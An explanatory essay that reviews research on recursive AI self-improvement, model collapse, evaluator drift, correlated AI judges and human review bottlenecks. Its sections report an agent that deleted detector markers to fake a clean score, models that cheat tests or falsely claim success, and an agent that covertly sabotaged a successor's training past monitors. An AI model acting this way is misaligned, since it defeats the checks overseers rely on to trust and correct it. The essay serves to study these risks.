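In the second type, collapse, a model trained on its own output gradually loses variety and accuracy. In the third, diversity collapse, a system that sets its own practice problems may settle on a narrow range that reliably earns rewards and stop learning.

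Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Lin in which a programming model's success rate rose and then fell during training, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward depended on whether the programs worked. Accurate feedback is therefore not enough to keep a loop stable.

In the fourth type, frame lock-in, a system keeps getting better at a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. For example, an agent might keep speeding up a program that nobody needs any more. Every measurement would be accurate, and every change would be a real improvement by the agent's own standard. To notice the problem, someone would have to question that standard, because the loop's metrics only measure progress against it.

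The evidence for frame lock-in is scattered. In one study cited by Chen and colleagues, agents rediscovering physical laws reached the right answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. In another, records of earlier failures sped agents up but could stop capable agents from trying a different approach.

Chen and colleagues argue that a system can detect the other three failures from quantities it already tracks. This seems too optimistic for self-confirming loops. Pu and colleagues describe paired systems, one setting tasks and the other solving them, that increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The systems themselves may be unable to distinguish this from growing agreement on right answers.

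### Model collapse, and what prevents it

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare patterns first and eventually degenerate. To see why, suppose a pattern occurs once in every 1,000 sentences and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the pattern. The next model then can't learn it or pass it on, so the loss is permanent unless new data comes from outside.

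Many took this as a warning that AI systems would run out of usable training data as their own writing filled the internet. Later work showed that the result depends on replacing the old data. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (cited in Pu et al.) kept the real data and added generated data to it, which preserves evidence that generated text might lose.

Checking the generated data can also help. Pu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, which found that repeated checks can protect a model over several rounds of training if the checker is accurate and covers enough cases. Yi and colleagues found that unreliable checks can slow or even reverse the improvement.

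Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, but that no practical system needs to be completely closed. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough. The paper cites a theoretical argument by Zenil that degeneration follows if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero as training continues.

A checker that changes along with the model may offer little protection against errors. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) considers programming models that learn from code written and reviewed by AI. If a model reviews its own code, its standards can drift along with the code it writes, so that it rates its own deteriorating style as good. Pu and colleagues describe research in which AI reviews became more favourable while the code got worse.

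### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a system can improve despite many unsuccessful changes. The system started with one simple coding agent, built around a language model that was never retrained. In each of 80 rounds, it chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants but giving every agent some chance. The chosen agent studied the records of its past attempts, proposed a new feature, and added it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempted benchmark tasks. It joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

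The best agent solved 50% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying several solutions and choosing the best.

Because of the archive, bad changes did less harm than in the example of 100 proposals. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder. They also tested a version that kept the archive but had the original agent make every change. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents in the full system had become better at improving their successors.

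Some of the measured progress was not real. During the Polyglot search, the system tested agents on at most 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 14% to 38%. Nearly a third of this gain disappeared on the full benchmark, probably because the search had partly selected agents that were lucky on the 50 tasks. Most of the gain remained, though, and improvements also carried over to other conditions. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. It also did much better than the original on SWE-bench when the researchers replaced its language model with a newer one.

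### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from inventing results. It sometimes wrote that all software tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers' software added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent's score fell.

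One agent reduced the problem legitimately and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after two changes to the original agent, but it had not solved the problem. One of the changes had removed the markers the detector relied on, which the instructions prohibited, so the detector found nothing.

Hiding the detector's code from the agents was not enough to prevent this kind of gaming, because they could still edit the part of the software that produced the markers. The gaming was more common when they could see the code. The agent that defeated the detector scored higher than the one that had made real progress, so a system that relied on the score alone would have chosen the wrong successor.

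### Improving the improver

According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead guides its search by the results of all of an agent's descendants. This helps because an agent's own score doesn't reliably predict how well its descendants will perform.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also let agents edit the procedure that decides what to improve, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents that evolved by reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots could then produce better agents for grading mathematics. Nearly all of this benefit came from the improved procedure rather than skill at the earlier tasks. The evaluation stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that improvement speeds itself up.

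An editable improver can also pass on its mistakes. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of the benchmark tasks given to Hyperagents involved websites with unverified security certificates. The improver added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which help a program confirm that it has reached the right website. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a benchmark without such websites.

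### Changing the evaluator too

If the evaluator changes along with the agent, the agent's score may rise only because the grading has become easier. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving old versions of a system and scoring them again with each new evaluator. If an unchanged version's score rises from 60 to 70 under the same test conditions, the evaluator has become more lenient.

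Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system in which evaluators evolve alongside the agents they grade. The search runs in stages, with one evaluator fixed during each stage. Meanwhile, the system tests rival evaluators on separate examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already graded. A rival replaces the current evaluator at the end of the stage only if it does better on these examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes scores from different standards.

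This system's best coding agent solved 82.1% of new tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with fixed evaluators. DeepSWE's software tests never changed, and the evolving evaluator added feedback by reviewing the code.

The system could also correct a biased evaluator. An AI reviewer evolved by an earlier method accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that a previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, though it was less accurate overall than the lenient one. This method treats every one of those earlier acceptances as a mistake, even if the paper deserved acceptance.

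The evidence is weaker for writing papers, where there are no software tests to check the results. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the new system's best writing agent, up from 21.8% for the earlier method. One of the reviewers came from the new system itself, and no humans reviewed the papers. The strictest reviewer accepted only 5%, up from 1%.

The system still relies on a fixed outside standard, so it is not open-ended self-improvement in Chen and colleagues' sense. Its guarantee is also limited. If each evaluator's estimated score on the known examples could be off by 3 percentage points, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse than its predecessor, and such losses could add up over many stages. Scoring every evaluator on all the examples would remove this error. But the examples could become outdated, because an evaluator can keep getting better at judging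 old papers while the agents learn to write papers unlike those.

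## Do epistemic limits matter more as the ability to self-improve grows?

A coding agent that overrates one of its own repairs does little damage, because the project's tests will usually expose the fault. An agent that overrates its plan for training a successor may do more, since the successor could repeat the error in everything it builds. Epistemic limits would then matter more as a system's ability to improve itself grew. The argument for this has five premises:

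1. A system's beliefs about itself shape its successors. In the research plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines, each AI system helps to decide whether its successor is safe to use.
2. Successors inherit mistakes. Pu and colleagues warn that unwanted behaviour may persist in successor systems.
3. The faculty that would detect a mistake can itself change. Chen and colleagues found that researchers now apply methods of self-improvement to the evaluators as well.
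4. Outside review becomes slower relative to the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.
5. Some mistakes do not lower measured performance, so nothing selects against them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) describes tools that could become very good at the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

If all five premises are true, the same flaw in self-assessment does more harm in a system with more power to improve itself. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because no single source makes all of it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closest, but it discusses only AI systems that do safety research.

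### Larger limits or larger consequences?

The five premises support only the claim that the same limits have larger consequences as the ability to self-improve grows. People often confuse this with the claim that the limits themselves grow, so that a more capable system knows itself less well.

The evidence that epistemic limits grow with capability is mixed. The impossibility theorems apply to weak and strong systems alike. Barkan and colleagues found less overconfidence in more capable models, but only in the Claude family. Models seem to misjudge themselves more on harder tasks, and developers give harder tasks to more capable systems. Frequent change is also a problem because, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), any step that changes what a system does invalidates every earlier description of it.

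The consequences of a system's mistakes can grow even while its judgement improves. Suppose a system makes 20 decisions about its own development in a year and gets 10% of them wrong. Its developers have time to review 100 decisions a year, so they review all 20 and catch both mistakes. Its successor makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets only 2% wrong, which is 20 mistakes. Developers who review 100 of those decisions at random will catch about two. The error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but about 18 mistakes a year now go undetected, where before there were none.

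The successor has also made 980 good decisions instead of 18. If each mistake only cancels out one good decision, the successor does far better overall. The argument therefore holds only if some mistakes do harm that no number of good decisions can offset. Disabling a safeguard might be one such mistake.

### How a mistake reaches the next system

Bowkis and colleagues consider a sequence of AI systems, each more capable than the last. Each system works with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developers put the new system to work, and it helps assess its successor. Each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to check the new system's research, because the next assessment depends on that. An honest mistake at any stage is enough to make the later assessments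 unreliable.

How far this applies elsewhere depends on how much a system relies on its own judgement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents proposed changes based on their beliefs about their own weaknesses, but the search favoured agents based on their benchmark results. A system's opinion of itself matters less the more often such results can settle whether a change is good.

A successor can inherit a flaw through its code, its training data or the measures that guide research. At present, people usually invent the measures of alignment (how well a system's aims match what people intend), and agents try to raise the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent the measures too. A flaw in one would then spread to all the later research that relies on it. Pu and colleagues add that a system may reinforce unwanted behaviour by changing which experiences it learns from or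 what its training rewards. The flaw could also be deliberate. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised a research agent inside an AI company could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

Even when each generation inherits mistakes from the last, the total grows without limit only if each mistake leads, on average, to at least one in the next generation. If each generation makes 10 new mistakes and keeps half of those it inherited, the total levels off at 20. If it keeps 90%, the total levels off at 100. Forethought, a research group, asks whether subtle errors would shrink or compound when AI systems evaluate other AI systems, but has no general answer. A mistake is most likely to multiply if it weakens the system's ability to find other mistakes.

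### When the evaluator has to improve

A system that could never change its evaluator would avoid that danger, but its improvement would be limited. Chen and colleagues describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement, and they argue that the loop can get no better than that signal. To get past that limit, the system has to improve the evaluator.

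*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop epistemically closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. Removing people from the loop doesn't by itself close it. A chess program that learns by playing itself may use no human games, but the rules still determine who wins. A system could therefore become fully autonomous and still learn from the world. On this account, the difficult case is when the evaluator has to improve, because generating more candidate changes doesn't provide a standard for choosing among them.

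*MetaRSI / RSI2* recommends that a system improve the signals it uses in its everyday work but never have access to the test that determines whether a claimed gain is accepted. It also proposes, as a law, that self-improvement is possible only in domains where something can check the results. Under this law, a system could still change in other domains, even if it could not improve itself there. A system that gets better at programming, for example, also makes choices about what to program and why. Its judgement about those choices could stay the same while its power to act on them grew, or a rewrite could alter that judgement with nothing to show whether it had got better or worse.

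### Reviewers who fall behind

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but people still have far more code to read, and they can't read it eight times as fast.

According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a change takes ten hours, eight to write and two to review. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the change takes three hours, and review grows from 20% of the time to 67%. Even if the writing took no time, the whole process would be only five times as fast. To go faster than that, a company has to review less carefully or let AI do more of the reviewing.

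An organization may find it hard to tell whether it still reviews an AI's work carefully enough. Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often, which the company treats as evidence that Claude's code works. It probably is evidence of that, but corrections would also become rarer if people had stopped looking closely. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

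Complexity may be a worse problem than speed. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) imagines that people must approve each step of a self-improvement process they no longer understand, and that they let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who learns that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, reviewers are unlikely to overrule a superhuman system on an unfamiliar one. In the extreme case, consulting people would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have preferences about its daily routine, but they don't help with the choice of country.

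Reviewers would also have to agree on what to look for. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members differed so widely because they had different outcomes in mind.

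Outside review can still find serious faults. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. By the time METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A three-month review is much less useful when a new model appears every two months than when one appears once a year.

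Limited access to evidence also constrains outside review. Salvaggio notes that METR later estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. METR had seen that evidence, but its readers could not use it to check the estimate.

The premise about slow review is therefore strong only where review requires human judgement. Proof checkers run faster on faster computers, and software tests can run on every change. As Forethought points out, human judgement gets relatively more expensive as machines take over the rest of research.

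### What selection leaves behind

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training eliminates 90% of those and none of the others. Only 28 mistakes remain, so the research is much better, but reviewers would miss 20 of them. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and they think it could leave AI research with more undetected mistakes than equivalent human research.

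In the example, though, the number of undetected mistakes stays at 20. A mistake can survive if nothing selects against it, but undetected mistakes become more common only if training favours them, for instance because a false report of success earns more approval than an honest report of failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that suggest this is a danger. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of attempts. Those cases were easy to catch because any apparent success at an impossible task must be false. False reports are harder to catch on ordinary research questions, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

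AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Human reviewers are unlikely to check for this mistake because a human researcher is unlikely to make it.

An overall assessment can be wrong even when reviewers can find no fault in any of the research behind it. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is scheming, and ten research papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high.

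### Facts, aims and philosophical questions

How long a mistake survives depends largely on what it is about.

| Mistake | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A faster program gives wrong results | Software tests, often within minutes |
| A training method works only on small models | A larger training run |
| A safety test does not predict how a system behaves in use | Harmful behaviour after release, perhaps too late |
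| A research programme pursues the wrong question | Better results from someone who chose another question, if anyone does |
| A system has a false view about which beings are conscious | No known test |

Experiments expose the mistakes at the top of the table regardless of how the system assesses itself. An agent's new program can fail its tests even if the agent is certain that it works. This is the strongest reply to the argument, and it applies to much of the work that AI systems now do.

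Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Fuzziness need not be a problem if people's judgements are reliable, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to state the rule they use. But when human judgement is systematically wrong, approval rewards the wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues think this is more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. A benchmark can measure an ability directly, but nobody can safely test whether a system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. A self-improving system might therefore get better at achieving its aims much faster than anyone, including the system, gets better at judging those aims.

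Philosophical questions are the extreme case. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Unlike a mathematical dispute, which a proof can settle, a philosophical debate may never end. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by Schmidhuber, that may revise its answer any number of times. It can eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether it has. Logical inductors have a similar drawback, since their guarantees also include no date by which they will be met.

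A self-improving system cannot avoid such questions entirely, because something has to determine what counts as an improvement. Dai fears that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would waste most of the future's potential. Forethought shares this concern and describes two possible mistakes, neither of which would lower a benchmark score: people or AI systems might hand the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or they might fail to treat conscious ones with dignity.

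Dai calls the study of philosophical reasoning metaphilosophy, and would like people to understand such reasoning about as well as they understand mathematics or science. Training a model to imitate philosophers might not be enough. In Dai's account, philosophers propose ideas, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both. Researchers might be able to train a model to evaluate arguments, but they have little data on how people come up with new ones, and they can't observe the slow changes in how people think. A commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they agreed. Dai replied that they might all fail on some class of problems nobody had thought to test.

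Forethought similarly contrasts two kinds of AI tool for finding truth, those for forecasting and those for conceptual research. A forecasting tool gets clear feedback, because events eventually prove it right or wrong. Researchers can get this feedback sooner by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. A tool for conceptual research gets much poorer feedback, because people find it hard to tell at the time whether an explanation is correct or only satisfying. If developers trained the tool on people's reactions, it might learn to persuade people rather than to give correct explanations.

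A commenter on Dai's later post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argued that people get lost in long chains of abstract reasoning, and that good philosophy should make them better at practical tasks such as building institutions. Practical success would then be a test of philosophy, though it seems a weak one for many of the questions that worry Dai, since a society could flourish for centuries with a false theory of consciousness. The same commenter suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. If so, a system could not be wrong about it, but people would still have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing decisions to something smarter than themselves.

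### Does skill at checkable questions carry over?

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars too distant ever to be seen again still exist. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and philosophical skill came as a by-product of general intelligence. AI systems might develop philosophical skill in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% or so chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

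One way to get there would be for human philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and for the best of these systems to grade the next generation. This works only if each generation can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can usually do this, but concedes that skill in argument might keep growing without bringing anyone closer to the truth. Fin Moorhouse, who hosts a podcast for Forethought, doubted that recursive evaluation works well enough.

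The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed another plan, in which developers would build several systems that reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuition, for example, while others might prefer simpler theories. The developers would see which system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask it questions whose answers nobody can check. If the same habits of thought help with both kinds of question, this method would select against bad judgement even where no test can detect it directly.

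Nobody can test that assumption on the questions that matter most. Researchers could test a weaker version by selecting systems that do well in one checkable field and seeing whether they also do better in another. The evidence so far gives some grounds for doubt. Two of the best agents of August 2026 performed near chance when choosing between research proposals. Salvaggio argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics owe much to training on answers that a program can check, and may not extend to other kinds of task. Models have also become good at writing, which no program can mark as right or wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people judge writing well enough for models to be trained on their opinions.

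### Would a better system find its own mistakes?

A more capable successor may notice errors that its predecessor missed. Anthropic describes a future in which models become good enough at research to solve alignment problems that people have not solved, or wise enough to halt development if the models can't solve them either. It also describes a future in which today's rare failures compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less well understood. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to tell which future they are heading for.

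The hopeful outcome requires the ability to find mistakes to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. That is plausible for mistakes about facts, since a successor can rerun its predecessor's experiments with better tools. It is less plausible for mistakes about aims, because a successor that inherits a false idea of what counts as a mistake can examine its own work skillfully and still find nothing wrong.

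Conitzer makes a similar point about leaving alignment research entirely to AI. Developers would still have to do one piece of alignment work themselves, which is building the system that does the research. Once they stepped back, that system would either be aligned with humanity or not. This division may be too strict, because a system that started out slightly wrong but kept looking for outside evidence might correct itself. But if it didn't, nobody else could correct it. Conitzer considers automated alignment better than nothing but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

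### Human science and slow loops

Human researchers can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and science has still made progress. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed in the aether, an invisible medium that supposedly carried light. The belief lasted until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. It did little harm in the meantime, and physicists kept the equations that describe light after they abandoned the aether.

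Bowkis and colleagues, who give this example, agree that repeated trial and error corrects science in the long run. They note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. It also works only if people survive their mistakes, and an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Human science also benefits from rival researchers who think differently and gain by exposing each other's errors. Copies of one model are more alike, and a system that improved itself alone would have no rivals unless it created some.

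The argument is also weaker if self-improvement is slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole process of AI development, including the people in it. In this model, a more capable system speeds up research only after a delay, part of the potential gain is lost in training and testing a successor, and further improvements become harder to find. Delays leave time for correction if they are long compared with the time it takes to notice a mistake. If a flaw takes two years to notice, developers who build a new generation every two years will have built one successor on top of it, while developers who build one every three months will have built eight.

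Nobody can safely assume that recursive self-improvement will be slow. In the blog post *Underdetermination at the frontier*, elsiejang1 writes that a workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that evidence is unlikely to settle in advance whether automated AI research will accelerate or level out. People who expect fast progress can call any bottleneck temporary, and people who expect slow progress can say that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones. elsiejang1 compares them to the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who correctly explained the odd orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, but was wrong when he explained Mercury's orbit the same way.

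### What would make the argument fail

Any one of the following would be enough to defeat the argument:

- Reliable outside evidence decides every important change, so that a system's opinion of itself affects only what it proposes.
- Each generation gets rid of most of the mistakes it inherits, and no single mistake does harm that later systems cannot undo.
- Independent review keeps up with the work in difficulty as well as speed.
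- Good judgement on checkable questions carries over to questions that nobody can check, and it improves as fast as the stakes rise.

Most changes to a program with good tests are already accepted or rejected on outside evidence, so the argument is weak for a system that only makes such programs faster. Nobody has shown that any of the four conditions holds for a system that also chooses its own aims, research priorities or standard of improvement.

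## What can make up for a system's limited knowledge of itself?

Most remedies for a system's limited self-knowledge reduce how much depends on that knowledge, by leaving decisions to a proof checker, a second model, a protected test or people outside the company. Learned self-monitoring and training in self-assessment are instead meant to improve the knowledge.

### Changes that carry a proof

Amin divides a self-modifying system into three parts. The substrate is the software that may change. The proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate, ideally a small, simple program, admits the change only if the evidence meets a written policy. Because the gate checks every proof, the proposer can be a language model that judges its own work badly.

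Earlier self-modifying software was hard to control. Languages such as 3-LISP let a program alter the rules that ran it, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko used rules of thumb to invent new rules of thumb. Researchers found such systems very hard to reason about and turned to safer techniques. Amin thinks self-modification deserves another try because proof checkers are now practical for large programs and language models can write changes together with their proofs.

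Amin's demonstration uses an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, meaning that whatever worked before must still give the same result. One change gave meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the numbers and gives 24. It came with a Lean proof that ordinary sums such as 1 + 2 were unaffected, and the gate accepted it. Another change would have doubled every numerical result. The gate rejected it because no proof could show that old programs would still give the same results.

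The guarantee covers only the written policy. A change that made (2 3 4) add the numbers and give 9 should pass just as easily, because the policy does not require changes to be useful. The policy would also block some repairs, because correcting a sum that the interpreter had always gotten wrong would change an existing result.

A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world. Pu and colleagues describe PerMIT, a system that stops untrusted information in an agent's memory from triggering sensitive actions without approval. Its Lean proof assumes that every piece of information is correctly labeled with its source. If a label is wrong, the proof is still valid but the protection can fail.

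In Amin's design, the policy can change through another gate one level up. Someone still has to choose the policy at the highest level in use, and no proof can show that they chose the right one.

### Why a second model may make the same mistake

Most changes come without a proof, so developers often use a second model to review them. This helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes. They may have learned from much of the same text, including its errors, and gone through similar training afterwards.

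Simply counting how often two models agree exaggerates their similarity, because accurate models agree often by chance. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A fairer measure counts only the agreement beyond chance:

**Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

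If these two models' results matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, but the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

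The similarity results come from multiple-choice questions and do not establish what causes the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in a larger collection of models. Pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often if they were more accurate, came from the same company or shared an architecture.

### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

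A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let ρ be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then:

**Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.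 Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

People disagree about many of these sentences, so a model that differs from the majority is not always wrong. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, on a different test where the judges chose the better of two answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied newer models on 400 choices of this second kind.

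| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Eleven models, large and small | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models came from different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of large and small models were only weakly correlated (0.07), so an older or weaker model might notice something that models as capable as the successor would all miss. But independence can't replace accuracy. The three leading models did slightly better than the mixed panel, even though the mixed panel had the most independent evidence.

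Suppose, for example, that an acceptance test uses two reviewers who each approve 30% of bad changes, and that a system adopts a change only if both approve. If their errors are independent, 9% of bad changes get through. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, 21% do.

Measuring the correlation requires examples with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small trusted set for this purpose. Nobody can measure the correlation on questions that have no agreed answer, and a correlation measured on easy questions may not hold for hard ones.

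Giving reviewers better evidence may help more than adding reviewers. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method that flags factual claims whose approval by a panel may rest on a shared error, and sends them to be checked against evidence. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, an agent secretly sabotaged the training of a successor while still doing well on its assigned task. Monitors caught more of the sabotage when they could read the agent's reasoning, but still missed some attacks.

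### Training a system to know when to hand work over

Developers can also train a system to give honest probabilities. One method penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it gives a probability of 70%, and about 0.27 if it gives 95%. The model minimises its average penalty by giving the true figure. Unlike telling a reviewer to look for bugs, this training changes the model itself.

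A system that can predict when it is likely to fail can decline a task or pass it on. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach small models to make this choice. One model solved 69% of a set of mathematics problems alone, and a much larger model solved 86%. When the small model chose which problems to pass to the large one, the two together solved 80%, compared with 72% when the same number of problems were passed on at random.

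Models trained to make this choice in mathematics or science also chose better in programming, without further training. They had apparently learned something about themselves, not only which problems are hard for everyone. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared the models with a rule that passed on the problems a different model most often failed in 32 attempts. The trained models chose better, although they saw only the text of each problem.

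Self-assessment also helped one model choose what to learn. Yang and colleagues had it pick medical questions it would probably have skipped, leaving out extreme cases, and then trained the original model on them. Training on this 5% of the available questions raised accuracy from 42% to 57%, while training on all of them raised it to 48%. For a smaller model, the selected questions were about as useful as the full set.

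This approach needs tasks with checkable answers, at least during training. A related method, published by Jung and colleagues in 2025, uses a model's confidence to decide when to ask a person, and comes with a mathematical guarantee about agreement with human judgements. Pu and colleagues point out that those judgements may be wrong.

Handing work over also requires someone or something better at it. The small models could pass problems to a much larger one, but the most capable system has no stronger model to use. It could turn to people, run a slower experiment or, if it is judging a change to itself, not make the change.

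### Learning to assess one's own learning

A system may need to judge its method of learning as well as its answers. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argued that self-improvement will otherwise stall. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and they divide it into three parts:

- Knowledge of one's abilities, the task and the available ways of learning.
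- Planning what to learn and how.
- Evaluation of whether the learning worked, so that the next plan is better.

They compare this to an athlete taking up a new sport. An athlete with good endurance but poor agility might plan drills with both in mind, track the results, and hire a coach when practising on their own stops helping.

In most systems today, people make these decisions in advance. Liu and van der Schaar expect these fixed arrangements to fail in two situations. The first is when the system faces a new kind of task, since a method that improves reasoning may be useless for teaching a robot to move its fingers. The second is when the system itself becomes more capable. For example, a training loop that relies on the system to check its own answers works less well once the system is better at producing answers than at checking them.

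Two of their examples show the difference. STaR, a method from 2022, trains a model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers. People chose the problems and the method, and the model doesn't monitor its own progress. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, keeps a library of skills it has learned and chooses its next goal based on what it can already do. It did better than versions that followed a fixed plan, including a plan written by an expert. But Voyager doesn't evaluate how it learns, and it uses the same procedure for every skill.

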